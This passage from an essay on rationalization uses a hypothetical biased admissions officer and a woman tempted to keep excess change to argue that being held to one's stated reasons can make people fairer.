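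Imagine an admissions officer who does this without exception. He has 100 Black applicants and 100 white ones, and in each group half are strong on scores and half on school records. If he judges every Black applicant by the weaker credential and every white applicant by the stronger one, he admits no Black applicants and all the white ones. Now suppose that after his first rejection he is stuck with his stated reason, that scores matter most, and has to apply it to everyone. He then admits 50 from each group. His reason was an excuse, but being bound by it makes him fairer than he would otherwise have been. (If Black applicants had lower scores on average because they had gone to worse schools, binding would help less, and the officer could go on doing harm with a clear conscience.)

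Being bound by a bad reason is therefore worse than being inconsistent when the reason recommends something harmful, but often better when the only thing wrong with it is why the speaker chose it. Even a harmful reason becomes easier to expose if the person who gave it applies it to everyone. Sooner or later a cashier will give Dana too little change and tell her this is how the game works. If she has been living by that principle, she has to accept the loss or give the principle up, but if she has used it only when it suits her, she can demand her money back and still use the excuse next time. How much harm she does before then depends on how soon such a case arises and whether anyone points it out.

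She could also catch the problem earlier. One remedy Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest for researchers is to be explicit about which conclusions they would prefer not to reach. At the newsstand, Dana could first admit that she would like to keep the $20 and then consider whether she may.
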